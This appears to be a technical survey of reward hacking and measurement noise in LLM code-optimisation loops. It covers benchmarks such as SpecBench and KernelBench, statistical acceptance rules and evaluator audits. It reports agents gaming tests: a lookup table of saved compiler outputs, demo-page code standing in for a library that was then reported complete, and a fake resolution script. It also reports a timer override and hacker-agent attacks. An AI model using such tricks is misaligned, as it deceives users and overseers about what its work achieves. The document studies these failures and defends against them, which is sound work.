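Zhao and colleagues suggest that the early steps find most of the real improvements and that later steps increasingly favour programs that exploit the score. The rise in the difference doesn't establish this, because the number of public gains also grows over a run. Suppose that 70% of public gains fail to carry over, both early and late. If the share of tasks with a public gain grows from 38% to 83%, the difference still rises from about 27 to 58 points. To show that the search gets worse, one would need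 to find that a smaller share of public gains carries over later in the run.

A longer search can still waste money or do harm. If 70% of its apparent successes are worthless, a user who pays for ten times as many steps gets many more worthless programs along with some good ones.

### Asking the model to review its own search

Zhao and colleagues also tested a remedy called retrospection. From time to time, the model receives the history of the run, including code changes and scores, and judges whether the search is exploiting the benchmark. If so, later prompts include a warning about it, but the score stays the same.

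In some runs, each step had a fixed chance of triggering a review. In others, a review followed every new best public score. These are the shares of runs labelled as hacking, averaged over the three models:

| When the model reviews the run | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| 10% chance after each step | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| 15% chance after each step | 61.5% | 42.7% |
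| 20% chance after each step | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After every new best score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Two of the settings cut the KernelBench rate by 17 and 19 points, but it is hard to see why about 15 reviews in a 100-step run would help when 10 or 20 do not. Unless another study finds the same pattern, the drop at 15% is poor evidence for reviewing at that frequency. Reviewing each new best score makes more sense, since that is when a hack would enter the search, but it raised the rate on ALE-Bench by about 21 points.

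The two benchmarks may differ because flaws are easier to see in a kernel than in a contest program. A model reading a kernel can notice that it disables gradients, but a contest program may rely on a constant that happens to suit the public test cases, and nothing in the code reveals that. EvoTrace's private tests showed large losses of this kind on AtCoder problems. Retrospection also leaves the incentive unchanged, because a program the model flags keeps its high score.

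### Large programs and tests of single features

*SpecBench* extends the same approach to whole programs. It has 30 tasks, from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. Each task includes a written specification and visible tests, most of which check one feature at a time. Hidden tests combine the features. For a database, the visible tests might separately check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, while a hidden test checks all three in one query.

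*SpecBench* defines its reward hacking gap as the percentage of visible tests passed minus the percentage of hidden tests passed. The agents start from empty functions, which presumably pass few tests of either kind, so this gap is close to the proxy gap defined above. Like the workshop study, *SpecBench* counts any such gap as reward hacking, whatever its cause.

Most agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their gaps grew with code size. The growth is 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size according to the abstract, but 27 points in the body, where the figure applies to the 90th percentile, the gap that only the worst tenth of runs exceed. The fit is loose, with an R² of 0.21, so code size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation.

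Size may not be the real cause, because the larger tasks have far fewer visible tests for their length:

| Size of reference program | Tasks | Average lines | Average visible tests | Visible tests per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 lines | 9 | 5,100 | 53 | 10.4 |
| 10,000 to 25,000 lines | 13 | 13,800 | 66 | 4.8 |
| Over 25,000 lines | 8 | 45,600 | 54 | 1.2 |

A large program with ten visible tests per 1,000 lines might have a much smaller gap. The warning still applies in practice if users don't write more tests as their programs grow.

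The choice of search strategy had no consistent effect. *SpecBench* compared AIDE's tree search with autoresearch and with Linear, which refines a single chain of programs as autoresearch does but returns the last program instead of the best. Claude Code had gaps of 43 to 48 points with all three. With Codex, AIDE gave the best hidden scores and autoresearch gave the largest gap. With OpenCode, an open-source agent that can use various models, AIDE gave the largest gap.

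More search steps did not close the gap either, and the worst gaps often grew. However, the gap can grow even when the program improves. If the visible score rises from 60% to 95% and the hidden score from 50% to 55%, the program is slightly better, but the gap has grown from 10 points to 40. A program that does nothing has a gap of zero. The hidden score therefore matters as well as the gap.

One run on the C compiler task did end with a much worse program. Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and saved the results in a 2,900-line table. Its program looked up the input in the table and produced code that printed the saved answer. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. AIDE chose the table-based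 program because it had the higher visible score.

Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the agent wrote separate code for each feature and the features didn't work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a joined table.

### Overfitting, incapacity or exploitation

*SpecBench* reports larger gaps for weaker models, as measured by MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. This may sound as if weaker models cheat more. But since all the models passed nearly all the visible tests,

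gap ≈ 100% − hidden score.

The finding is therefore almost the same as saying that weaker models do worse on the harder tests, as they would if they simply couldn't finish the job.

A compiler in the appendix shows that a gap can appear even without any optimisation for *SpecBench*'s visible tests. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it under human supervision, using a different test suite. The compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Almost the entire gap came from its failure to reject invalid programs, such as one that declares the same variable twice. The other suite had checked only valid programs. *SpecBench* counts this as reward hacking too, but it would be more accurate to call it an untested requirement.

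A gap alone can't distinguish between a program that fits the visible tests too closely, a model that isn't able to do better and a program that gets around the task. Further experiments could help to tell them apart:

| Cause | What it might look like in a compiler | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | The code handles only the forms of each feature that appear in the visible tests | It fails new tests of the same single features |
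| Incapacity | The model can't design a compiler whose features work together | It still fails after seeing tests that combine features, but a stronger model succeeds |
| Exploitation | The program looks up saved answers | It fails a visible test after someone renames a variable in the test program |

*SpecBench* reports one such experiment, in which the agents could also see tests that combined features. The gap on one database task fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agents were able to do the work but had lacked a reason to. However, that task has only 11 hidden tests, so each is worth about 9 points. The gap grew by 25 points on the C compiler task and hardly changed on several others. A more natural explanation for those results is that the agents could not do the work.

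*Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 the same task with and without tests they could run. The agents had to rebuild an interactive table for web pages as a reusable library in a different programming framework. The 222 tests check the table's behaviour on a demo page that is supposed to use the library. In six runs, the agents had no access to the tests. In the other 12, they could run the tests and see which ones failed, but could not read the test code.

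Without the tests, the agents wrote real but incomplete libraries that passed between 148 and 189 tests. With them, 11 of the 12 runs passed 221 or 222. However, in seven of those 11, the demo page had its own code for functions such as sorting and selecting rows, while the library's version was missing or unused. The researchers confirmed this by replacing library functions with code that does nothing. All 29 column-resizing tests still passed in one GPT-5.5 run, whereas 12 of the 29 failed in a Claude run where the page used the library.

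Inability alone does not explain this, at least for Claude. In four runs, Claude passed all 222 tests with a page that used the library for all four functions the researchers checked. GPT-5.5 never did both. It delivered a real library only once in this group, when it ignored the tests, and that library passed 161 of them. Putting the code in the demo page may have been the only way GPT-5.5 could pass nearly all the tests.

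Ma and colleagues don't call this reward hacking, because the tests have no flaw and a correct library would pass them all. They leave open whether the agents lacked integrity or competence. One agent planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", which suggests a deliberate choice. But the same agent later reported that the library was complete, so it may not have noticed the problem. The study covers a single task and 18 runs, which is too little to show how common this is.

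Exploitation is easier to identify when researchers can remove the shortcut. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, did this with benchmarks based on public software projects, where an agent might find the published fix instead of writing its own. It removed each project's history, blocked most internet access and compared the new scores with the old ones. If a score drops, the agent probably relied on the shortcut, though it may also have lost information it was using legitimately.

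Code that looks like an exploit can be a mistake. Agarwal and colleagues found a kernel that applied softmax to blocks of 1,024 numbers instead of whole rows. Each row of its output added up to 384 instead of 1, but each number was so small that the evaluator accepted the output. The LLM had written this kernel without searching for a higher score, so an error is at least as likely as an attempt to cheat. A table of saved answers is much harder to write by accident. Reading the code may be enough in such clear cases, since Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found in *EvilGenie* that held-out tests added little to an LLM judge.

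Sometimes the hidden tests are at fault. OpenAI examined SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software, and estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Some hidden tests require details that the task description doesn't mention and that a programmer couldn't reasonably guess. For example, a task might ask for a list of users while a hidden test requires alphabetical order. A program that returns the right users in another order does what the user asked but fails the test, which widens the gap.

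## Noise and the accept-or-reject rule

Even an evaluator that measures the right thing can mislead the search, because many scores vary between runs. A model's training loss depends on the random seed, for example, and the same program can take longer to run the second time. An optimiser that keeps every edit with a better score will keep some that scored better only by chance, and in some conditions it makes the program steadily worse.

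### Karpathy's autoresearch

One of the simplest loops of this kind is autoresearch, which Andrej Karpathy released in 2026. An LLM agent edits the training script of a small language model, trains the model for five minutes on one GPU, and measures its loss on text it wasn't trained on. The agent keeps the edit if the loss has fallen and otherwise restores the previous version. According to programmerraja's *Autoresearch*, a cycle takes five to seven minutes, so the agent can try 200 to 290 edits a day.

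The loss is measured in bits per byte of text. This measure doesn't depend on the model's vocabulary size, so it can be used to compare different architectures (Garry's List, *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*).

In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) compared this loop with older algorithms for tuning hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate. They gave each method 24 hours of GPU time and ran it three times. Every run started from a loss of about 0.991. These are some of the best losses, averaged over the three runs:

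| Method | What it may change | Best loss (± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur, Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 |
| TPE (classical) | 14 settings | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 |
| Autoresearch agent, Claude Opus 4.6 | the whole script | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 |
| CMA-ES (classical) | 14 settings | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 |
| Autoresearch agent, Qwen3.5-27B | the whole script | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 |
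| Autoresearch agent, Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 |

Centaur is the paper's own hybrid, in which CMA-ES makes most of the choices and an LLM can override it on 30% of the trials. The LLM adds knowledge that CMA-ES lacks, for example that power-of-two batch sizes suit the hardware.

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that code-editing agents narrow the gap to the classical methods but do not close it. With Opus 4.6, the evidence for a remaining gap is very weak, because the agent's average is 0.0002 worse than TPE's and the standard error of that difference is about 0.0019. Newer models may do better. The comparison still shows that a classical algorithm is a strong baseline when the useful changes are mostly numerical.

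The amount of noise in such a loop depends on the setup. In *Who Moved the Frontier?*, Zanolini and Le (2026) trained a small language model repeatedly and found a typical standard deviation of 0.038 bits per byte, more than twice the total improvement in most of the runs above. When they submitted an edit that only renamed a variable, a rule that compared single runs accepted it 8 times out of 20.

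The noise in the study by Ferreira and colleagues must have been far smaller than 0.038. The agent limited to 14 settings tried 289 edits, and its best one beat the starting loss by less than 0.001. If the noise had been 0.038, luck alone would have produced a much larger apparent gain.

### How "keep if better" can do harm

Let Δ be the true change an edit makes to the program, and d the change the evaluator measures. Suppose Δ is normally distributed with mean −1 and standard deviation 1, so about 16% of edits are real improvements. The measurement adds independent normal noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

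The variance of d is then 1 + 1 = 2, and half of it comes from real differences between edits. The best estimate of Δ therefore starts at the average of −1 and moves half as far as the measurement does:

E[Δ | d] = −1 + ½(d + 1) = −0.5 + 0.5d.

An edit with a measured gain of 0.4 has an expected true change of −0.3. An edit is more likely than not to be a real improvement only if its measured gain is above 1.

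If the optimiser accepts every edit with d > 0, it accepts 24% of them. Their average measured gain, with φ and Φ as the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal, is

−1 + √2 × φ(1/√2) / (1 − Φ(1/√2)) = −1 + √2 × 0.311/0.240 ≈ 0.83.

Putting 0.83 into the formula for E[Δ | d] gives −0.5 + 0.5 × 0.83 ≈ −0.08. The average accepted edit therefore makes the program slightly worse, even though the logged gain is 0.83.

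If the optimiser averages four measurements of each edit, the noise variance falls to ¼ and the variance of d to 1.25. The share of that variance that comes from real differences rises to 1/1.25 = 0.8, and the estimate of the true change becomes −0.2 + 0.8d. The accepted edits have an average measured gain of 0.61, so their expected true change is −0.2 + 0.8 × 0.61 ≈ +0.29. The edits accepted from the same proposals now improve the program on average.

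The assumption that most edits do harm is realistic in at least one setting. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions and checked each version on 600 held-out questions. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites did, depending on the model and task. *Rehearse* (2026) reports a milder decline in the logs of another research agent. The share of edits that improved the score fell from 70% in the first two iterations to 43% from the sixth onwards, and the average gain from a successful edit fell from 3.6% to 0.3%. The noise stays the same while the real gains shrink, so a rule that works early in a run can fail later.

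### The optimizer's curse

Picking the best of many candidates causes a similar error even if none of them does harm. Suppose 100 candidates are equally good and their scores differ only by normally distributed noise. The highest score has a median of about 2.46 standard deviations above the true value, because Φ(2.46)^100 ≈ 0.5, and a mean of about 2.5. On average, the winner therefore looks about 2.5 noise standard deviations better than it is, even though each score on its own is an unbiased estimate.

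Smith and Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper on decision analysis. The usual correction is to shrink each estimate towards the average, as the formula for E[Δ | d] does.

Hu and Tang measured the curse in GEPA, the prompt optimiser mentioned earlier. With only 16 validation questions, the apparent gain on one classification task, based on GEPA's own scores, was 38.8 percentage points, but the held-out gain was 19.2. On another, the apparent gain was 18.8 points and the held-out gain was 1.2. When they started GEPA from its own best program, it reported a gain of 25 points on each task, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

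The winner's curse also affects later decisions if the optimiser stores the winner's score. In the worked example, the optimiser remeasured both programs for every comparison. Suppose instead that each new edit must beat the best score so far, and that the starting program and 100 edits are all equally good. The first edit sets a new record with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/3, and the hundredth with probability 1/101. These probabilities add up to about 4.2, so the optimiser accepts about four useless edits on average, compared with about 50 if it remeasures both programs each time.

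The high stored score also blocks real improvements. After those 100 edits, a new edit that is truly better by one noise standard deviation beats the stored score only 8% of the time, compared with 76% if both programs were measured afresh.

Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. Their data fit it, since the measured gains from edits that replaced a previously selected instruction exceeded the true gains by less than a model without lock-in predicts. But they did not isolate the cause, and drawing new questions each round did not raise the final gain in the one setting where they tried it.

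### Margins and repeated runs

An optimiser can protect itself by requiring a minimum gain, by measuring more often, or by repeating only the promising comparisons. Here is what each rule gives in the worked example, where one measurement is a fresh run of both programs:

| Rule | Edits accepted | True change per accepted edit | Total true change from 100 measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept if d > 0 | 24% | −0.08 | −2.0 |
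| Accept if d > 1 | 8% | +0.32 | +2.5 |
| Average four measurements, accept if above 0 | 19% | +0.29 | +1.3 |
| If d > 0, measure again and accept if both are above 0 | 11% | +0.33 | +3.0 |

Repeating the promising comparisons does best here because 76% of the edits fail the first measurement and need no second one. Averaging four measurements of every edit wastes most of the measurements on bad edits. But if proposals take most of the resources and measurements take almost none, averaging does best. From 100 proposals, it yields +5.4, compared with +3.7 for the repeated check and +2.5 for the margin.

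If the noise is independent for each edit, Hu and Tang's formula for the best margin in a single decision is

margin = −μ × e²/s²,

where μ is the average true change, s its standard deviation and e that of the noise. In the example this gives 1 × 1/1 = 1. If the edits differed less, with s = 0.5, the margin would have to be 4. A user rarely knows μ and s, and has to estimate them from a pilot run with a large test set.

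*AutoScientists* (2026) describes a rule that needs only the noise level σ of a single run. The rule accepts gains above 2σ at once. It reruns smaller gains with a new seed and accepts them only if both runs beat the incumbent. The system estimates σ from pairs of runs of the same code, as the square root of the sum of squared differences divided by twice the number of pairs. If three pairs differ by 1, 2 and 3, σ is √(14/6) ≈ 1.5.

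Requiring a candidate to beat the incumbent twice screens out fewer useless edits if only the candidate is rerun. If the incumbent's score comes from a single ordinary run, a useless edit beats it twice whenever that run is the worst of the three, so about a third of useless edits pass. Rerunning the incumbent for the second comparison would reduce that to about a quarter.

Every stricter rule also rejects some good edits. *ScienceClaw* (2026) gives an example with two test episodes, in which a good candidate improves each episode with probability 0.5 and worsens it with probability 0.1. This candidate passes 65% of the time if it must improve more episodes than it worsens, and 25% of the time if it must improve both. For a useless candidate that improves each episode by luck with probability 0.2 and worsens it with the same probability, the stricter rule cuts the pass rate from 28% to 4%.

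The simple rule also favours programs with erratic scores. An edit with a true change of −1 passes 16% of the time if its noise has a standard deviation of 1, but 31% if the standard deviation is 2. In the worst case, a candidate's code can influence the noise in its own score. Zanolini and Le describe a public contest, ECDSA.Fail, whose evaluator derived the test inputs from the submitted file. Contestants could change a meaningless number in the file to draw new inputs until they got a lucky set, and 19 of 400 accepted submissions did only that. Drawing the inputs after submission would prevent this.

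### Paired tests and fresh seeds

Running both programs on the same inputs, with the same random seeds, removes the noise they share. If each score has variance σ² and the two scores have correlation ρ, the variance of their difference is 2σ²(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.75, this is a quarter of the value for independent scores, the same reduction as averaging four independent runs of each program. The benefit disappears if the edit changes the order in which the program uses its random numbers, because the same seed then no longer gives both programs the same random numbers at the same steps.

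An optimiser that uses one seed throughout may also pick a winner that happens to suit that seed. In *MedForge-RSI* (2026), a study of self-improving medical image detectors, the best single result was 87.0. Two more runs of the same configuration with new seeds scored 76.5 and 74.5, and the average was no better than that of a system without learning.

The repeat also has to include the step that causes the noise. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that the variance between training runs was about twice the variance from the choice of test questions. If those are the only two sources, an unlimited supply of questions would remove only a third of the total variance. To reduce the rest, the user has to retrain the model, which takes far more computing than retesting it. When the candidate is itself an optimiser, as in the work of Srikanth and colleagues, noise from both levels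 adds up.

Confirming a program's score also does not confirm the idea behind it. In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had agents write new programs from descriptions of selected ones. Across 31 classification tasks, the selected programs scored about 0.4 points higher on average than the new versions. In one follow-up analysis, most of the difference came from a single task, so its usual size is uncertain. A user who wants to reuse an idea elsewhere should still test a new implementation of it.

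### Sequential tests

A fixed number of repeats is too many for an obvious improvement and too few for a small one. A sequential test instead keeps adding repeats until the evidence is strong enough. *PACE* (Shawn, 2026) proposes a sequential test that works like a series of bets.

The optimiser runs the incumbent and the candidate on the same problems and ignores those that both solve or both fail. It starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets half of the current stake on the candidate for each remaining problem. The stake is multiplied by 1.5 if the candidate solves the problem and by 0.5 if the incumbent does. The optimiser accepts the candidate if the stake reaches 20 and rejects it if the problems run out first.

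When the candidate is no better than the incumbent, each bet is fair or unfavourable, so the expected stake never rises above 1. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%, however often the optimiser checks. Eight wins in a row are enough to reach 20, because 1.5⁸ is about 25.6. But at this bet size, the stake tends to shrink unless the candidate wins more than about 63% of the problems on which the two differ, so the test often misses small improvements.

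Shawn tried the betting test on small Qwen models that edited their own prompts. In runs where no real improvement was possible, the "keep if better" rule accepted 13 to 21 useless edits per run, and the most fragile model lost 4.9 percentage points of accuracy. The betting test accepted almost none. When a single large improvement was available, the betting test found it with about 18% fewer evaluations.

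The 5% limit applies to each candidate separately. A run with 200 useless candidates could still accept up to ten of them on average.

### Statistical gates on self-modification

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, set a limit for the whole run. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes its own code only after proving that the change is useful. Wu and colleagues replace the proof with a statistical test and give the entire run an error budget δ, for example 5%. One way to divide it is to allow the k-th test an error probability of

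α_k = δ / [k(k + 1)].

The first test is allowed a 2.5% chance of a false acceptance, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. These chances never add up to more than 5%, however many tests there are, so the probability that the run ever accepts an edit that isn't a true improvement is at most 5%.

The guarantee holds only if the optimiser fixes the candidate before it draws the confirmation data, counts failed tests against the budget, and installs exactly the version it tested. The candidate must also be unable to change the evaluator, the test or the record of the budget.

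The required amount of data can be large. For scores between 0 and 1, Wu and colleagues show that one standard test detects a true gain μ with probability 1 − β if the number of paired measurements is above

(2/μ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))².

Detecting a gain of 0.10 with 80% probability takes about 2,000 pairs in the first test and 3,300 in the tenth. Detecting a gain of 0.02 takes 25 times as many, or about 51,000 and 82,000. These are safe upper estimates, and a test suited to the data may need fewer.

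Wu and colleagues tested the gate on two proposals in an actual training loop. The first gained 11.7 percentage points on the development images and 11.9 on the confirmation images, so the gate accepted it. The second gained 0.4 points on the development images but lost slightly on the confirmation images, and the gate rejected it.

### Why a held-out set wears out

Confirming results on fresh data takes substantial resources, so many optimisers reuse one held-out set. Each score gives the optimiser some information about that set, which it can use to fit later candidates to it.

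Suppose 100 programs answer a held-out set of 100 yes-or-no questions at random. Their true accuracy is 50%, but the best will score about 62% by luck. An optimiser that sees only the scores, not the answers, can keep the higher-scoring half and take their majority vote on each question. These programs are each right on about 54% of the questions, but their majority vote is right on about 71%. On new questions, the vote would still be right only 50% of the time. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack of this kind on machine-learning contests.

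Their Ladder rule limits what each submission can reveal. The system announces a new best score only if it beats the old one by more than a fixed step, and rounds it to a multiple of that step. Otherwise it repeats the old score. For k submissions and n test examples, the error of the announced best score is, with high probability, at most on the order of

(ln(kn)/n)^(1/3).

The number of submissions has little effect on the bound, because it enters only through a logarithm. But halving the bound takes more than eight times as many test examples.

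*The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) presents Thresholdout, an algorithm that scores each candidate on both the training set and the held-out set. If the two scores agree within a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out set. If they disagree, it returns the held-out score with some random noise added and subtracts one from a fixed budget B. It stops answering when the budget runs out. To keep all m answers within τ of the true scores, the held-out set needs roughly √B × ln(m)/τ² examples, ignoring constants and smaller factors. The optimiser can therefore test a huge number of candidates, as long as few of them overfit.

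*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter version to self-improving agents. Its system, REUSE, tells the LLM only which candidate it accepted, if any. Later candidates can then depend on the held-out set only through this history of decisions, so the test can allow for every possible history. If each round has eight candidates and the optimiser has accepted three edits before round 100, there are about 80 million possible histories.

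The drawback is that gains must be larger in later rounds for the test to detect them. By the paper's formula, if two programs give different results on 10% of 2,000 test cases, the smallest gain that REUSE can reliably detect at a 5% error limit is about 2.7 percentage points in round 1 and about 6 points in round 100, after three acceptances. With 10,000 test cases, the figures are 1.2 and 2.7 points. The LLM also gets no error messages from the held-out set and needs separate development data to learn from.

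These are worst-case calculations. Sun and colleagues note that reused benchmarks often show less overfitting in practice than the theory allows for.

### Do stricter rules produce better programs?

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE in 30 runs of 200 rounds, in which an LLM improved a program that classifies land by forest cover type. With 2,000 test cases, a rule that accepted the best-scoring candidate accepted 13 edits per run, 19% of which were not real improvements. REUSE accepted about three edits per run, and all of them were real improvements. The final programs were almost equally good, with true gains of 7.04 and 7.02 percentage points, because the real improvements outweighed the false acceptances. An older correction that divides the error budget equally among all possible tests gained only 2.35 points because it rejected too many good edits.

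In a preregistered study, Hu and Tang found that none of the stricter rules they tested reliably beat "keep if better" over whole runs. On one task, a conventional significance test lost 7.4 and 12.3 points of the gain. They also didn't confirm the steady decline Shawn had seen. In the setting where they most expected it, "keep if better" ended 0.6 points below the starting instruction, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

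Wu and colleagues' gate did help in a simulation about choosing settings for numerical integration. Accepting edits after eight measurements led to at least one false acceptance in 76.5% of runs. The gate had none in 2,000 runs and raised the final success rate from 75.8% to 77.7%, but it used 8.9 times as many measurements. A plain 5% test for each edit did just as well with slightly fewer measurements than the gate.

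A strict rule is most justified when real improvements are rare or a bad edit would do serious damage. Otherwise a simple rule may find an equally good program, but the gain recorded in its log will be too large. Hu and Tang suggest checking the gain with a small audit. They scored the first and last instructions on 64 questions the search had never used, which took a tenth of the run's evaluation budget. This removed the exaggeration on average, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

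### When errors have heavy tails

All the calculations with normal noise assume that very large errors are extremely rare. With heavy-tailed errors, more selection can mean less improvement.

Suppose the true changes follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and 99% of the measurements are exact. The other 1% contain a glitch that adds more than x to the score with probability 1/x, for any x above 1. Among ten candidates there is usually no glitch, so the best program, which is about 1.5 better than average, gets the best score. Among 10,000 candidates there are about 100 glitches, and the largest adds around 100 to the score. The candidate with that glitch wins almost regardless of its quality, so the expected true gain falls close to that of an average edit, which is zero here but would be negative if the average edit did harm.

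Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) give a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, where the score is the sum of the true value and an error. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavy tail compared with it, selecting more strongly on the score eventually yields no more true value than choosing at random. With light-tailed errors, stronger selection keeps increasing the true value.

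Averaging doesn't help in this example. The average of four runs exceeds a large x about as often as a single run does, because a glitch has to be four times as large to push the average past x, but there are four chances of one. The median works much better. The median of five runs is a glitched run only if at least three of the five have glitches, which happens about once in 100,000 times.

It is unclear how often code optimisers face such errors. The noise in Zanolini and Le's training runs was fairly close to a normal distribution. Timings on a shared machine may be worse, because another job can slow down the incumbent's run and make a candidate look very fast by comparison.

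### When accepted edits help on average

A measured gain can contain an error that repeats as well as one that changes from run to run:

d = Δu + b + ε.

Here Δu is the true change in the real objective u, b is the bias (the repeatable error in the score for this edit), and ε is the noise. Accepted edits improve u on average when E[Δu | accepted] is above zero. It is enough that three conditions hold:

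- The noise averages zero for every candidate, and the deciding measurement is new or the rule corrects for reuse.
- The margin and the number of runs are large enough that even an edit which barely passes has an expected Δu of at least zero.
- The bias is too small to reverse that result.

More runs reduce only the error from noise, ε. If the worked example had no noise but had a bias with standard deviation 1 that varied independently between edits, each accepted edit would still change the program by −0.08 on average. Taking four or more measurements of each edit would make no difference, because every run of the same edit would repeat the same error. A margin of 1 would still help, as long as the biases stayed random.

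Scoring errors rarely stay random in a search, because later edits build on accepted programs that exploit a flaw, and the bias b then grows in the direction the score rewards. Wu and colleagues state that their gate can't repair a misspecified objective. In the sorting example, testing on another thousand lists without repeated numbers would only increase the statistical confidence in the bitmap sort.

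## Checks on the evaluator and on the winning program

A single test list with a repeated number would have exposed the flaw in the sorting evaluator. A user can look for such flaws before the search starts, block known tricks while it runs, and examine the winning program afterwards.

### Audits before the run

The most direct way to test an evaluator is to give it programs whose quality the user already knows. For the sorting file, the user could submit a correct merge sort, a function that returns the list unchanged, and a function that sorts but drops repeated numbers. `evaluate` rejects the second program but accepts the third, so the user would find the flaw in a few minutes.

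Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, checked whether wrong fixes could pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which AI agents fix bugs in real Python projects. Each project's own tests decide whether a fix works. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write deliberately wrong fixes for 49 tasks and ran the tests on them. On 14 tasks (reported as 28.5%), at least one wrong fix passed. The model's first attempt passed on nine of these, and a later attempt passed on the other five after the model had seen why its earlier ones failed. The model calls cost about $6. The sample covered only two of the benchmark's 12 projects, so the rate may be quite different in the other ten.

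Rajan also compared the results of 134 AI submissions on the 14 hackable tasks with their results on the other 35. After Rajan adjusted for human ratings of difficulty, the pass rate was 14.1 percentage points higher on the hackable tasks, with a 95% interval of 11.8 to 16.5.

That interval is too narrow because it is calculated as if the 134 results were independent, although they all come from the same 49 tasks. Its width implies a standard error of about 14 points for a single submission, and adding submissions can't average out chance differences between the tasks in each group. Pass rates also don't show whether the extra passes were wrong fixes or whether the hackable tasks were just easier.

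Repairing weak tests is harder than finding them. Rajan had an LLM write new tests for 11 of the weakest tasks, then ran each new test on the project's own correct fix. Of 105 tests with a clear result, 65 failed on that fix. One of them checked that a Django function decodes HTML symbols, but the function is meant to encode them. An LLM judge that read the new tests without running them had approved repairs for 10 of the 11 tasks. Discarding the tests that failed on the correct fix left three repaired tasks, and letting the LLM try again raised this to nine. Those nine still depend on the judge's opinion, because the repair procedure did not run the new tests on the wrong fixes they were supposed to catch.

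### Attack and repair

Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, automated both steps. They first told three leading models to cheat on 1,968 command-line tasks without seeing the scoring code, and the models succeeded on 323 tasks (16%). One task required a virtual display with three screen resolutions. An agent replaced the command that reports the resolutions with a script that printed the expected text, instead of setting up the display.

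The repair loop uses three LLM agents. The hacker gets up to three attempts to pass the evaluator without doing the task. If it succeeds, the fixer edits the evaluator to block that trick. The solver then does the task honestly, and the system keeps the edit only if the solver passes. The loop repeats until the hacker fails three times in a row or the task has gone through ten rounds.

In this loop, the hacker can read the scoring code, so it is more dangerous than an attacker who has to guess. Fixers also share their repairs between tasks that use the same scoring code. A typical flaw is that KernelBench measures time with Python's `time.perf_counter`, which a candidate can replace with a function that always returns zero. The sorting file has the same weakness. The first sort would appear to take negative time, because the clock would jump back to zero while it was being timed.

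Zhong and colleagues ran the loop with a fairly weak model, Gemini 3 Flash. They then had stronger models attack the repaired evaluators without seeing the code:

| Benchmark and attacker | Successful attacks, before and after | Honest solutions accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% → 0% | 98% → 98% |
| KernelBench, Claude Opus 4.7 | 61% → 0% | 90% → 92% |
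| Terminal Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% → 17% | 76% → 65% |

The KernelBench figures for honest solutions include a correction made after the loop had finished. To save time, the researchers had used a fixed reference solution in the loop instead of an LLM solver. That solution never calls PyTorch's standard function for compiling custom kernels, so the loop did not detect when a repair blocked the function. The final evaluator stopped every attack but rejected every honest kernel. The researchers then showed the fixer some of the rejected kernels and had it relax the rules.

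Applying the same relaxation to the evaluator from round 5 let 61% of Gemini's attacks succeed again. Much of the protection at that stage had come from rules that were too strict. By round 8, the other defences were enough to stop the attacks.

An attack on KernelBench counted as successful only if it produced a reported speedup of at least 12 times, so the zeros don't rule out smaller exaggerations. The researchers also tested only one task, although the others use the same scoring code.

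Terminal Bench is harder to repair because each task needs its own tests. Repairs lowered the attacker's success rate only from 50% to 39% when it had been told about published tricks. Some repairs also ruled out valid approaches. On a task about debugging a statistical model, the fixer added a comparison with a reference calculation, which rejected solutions that had legitimately changed the formula.

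A stricter evaluator may be worthwhile for a code optimiser even if it rejects some legitimate programs. Each of those rejections wastes one evaluation, while an accepted hack can become the parent of many later programs. Strictness is less worthwhile if it rules out the approach that would have worked best.

### Google's checks during the run

Google Cloud recommends five checks for AlphaEvolve. It does not report how often they catch a cheat, but the reasons for them are fairly clear:

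| Check | Reason | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
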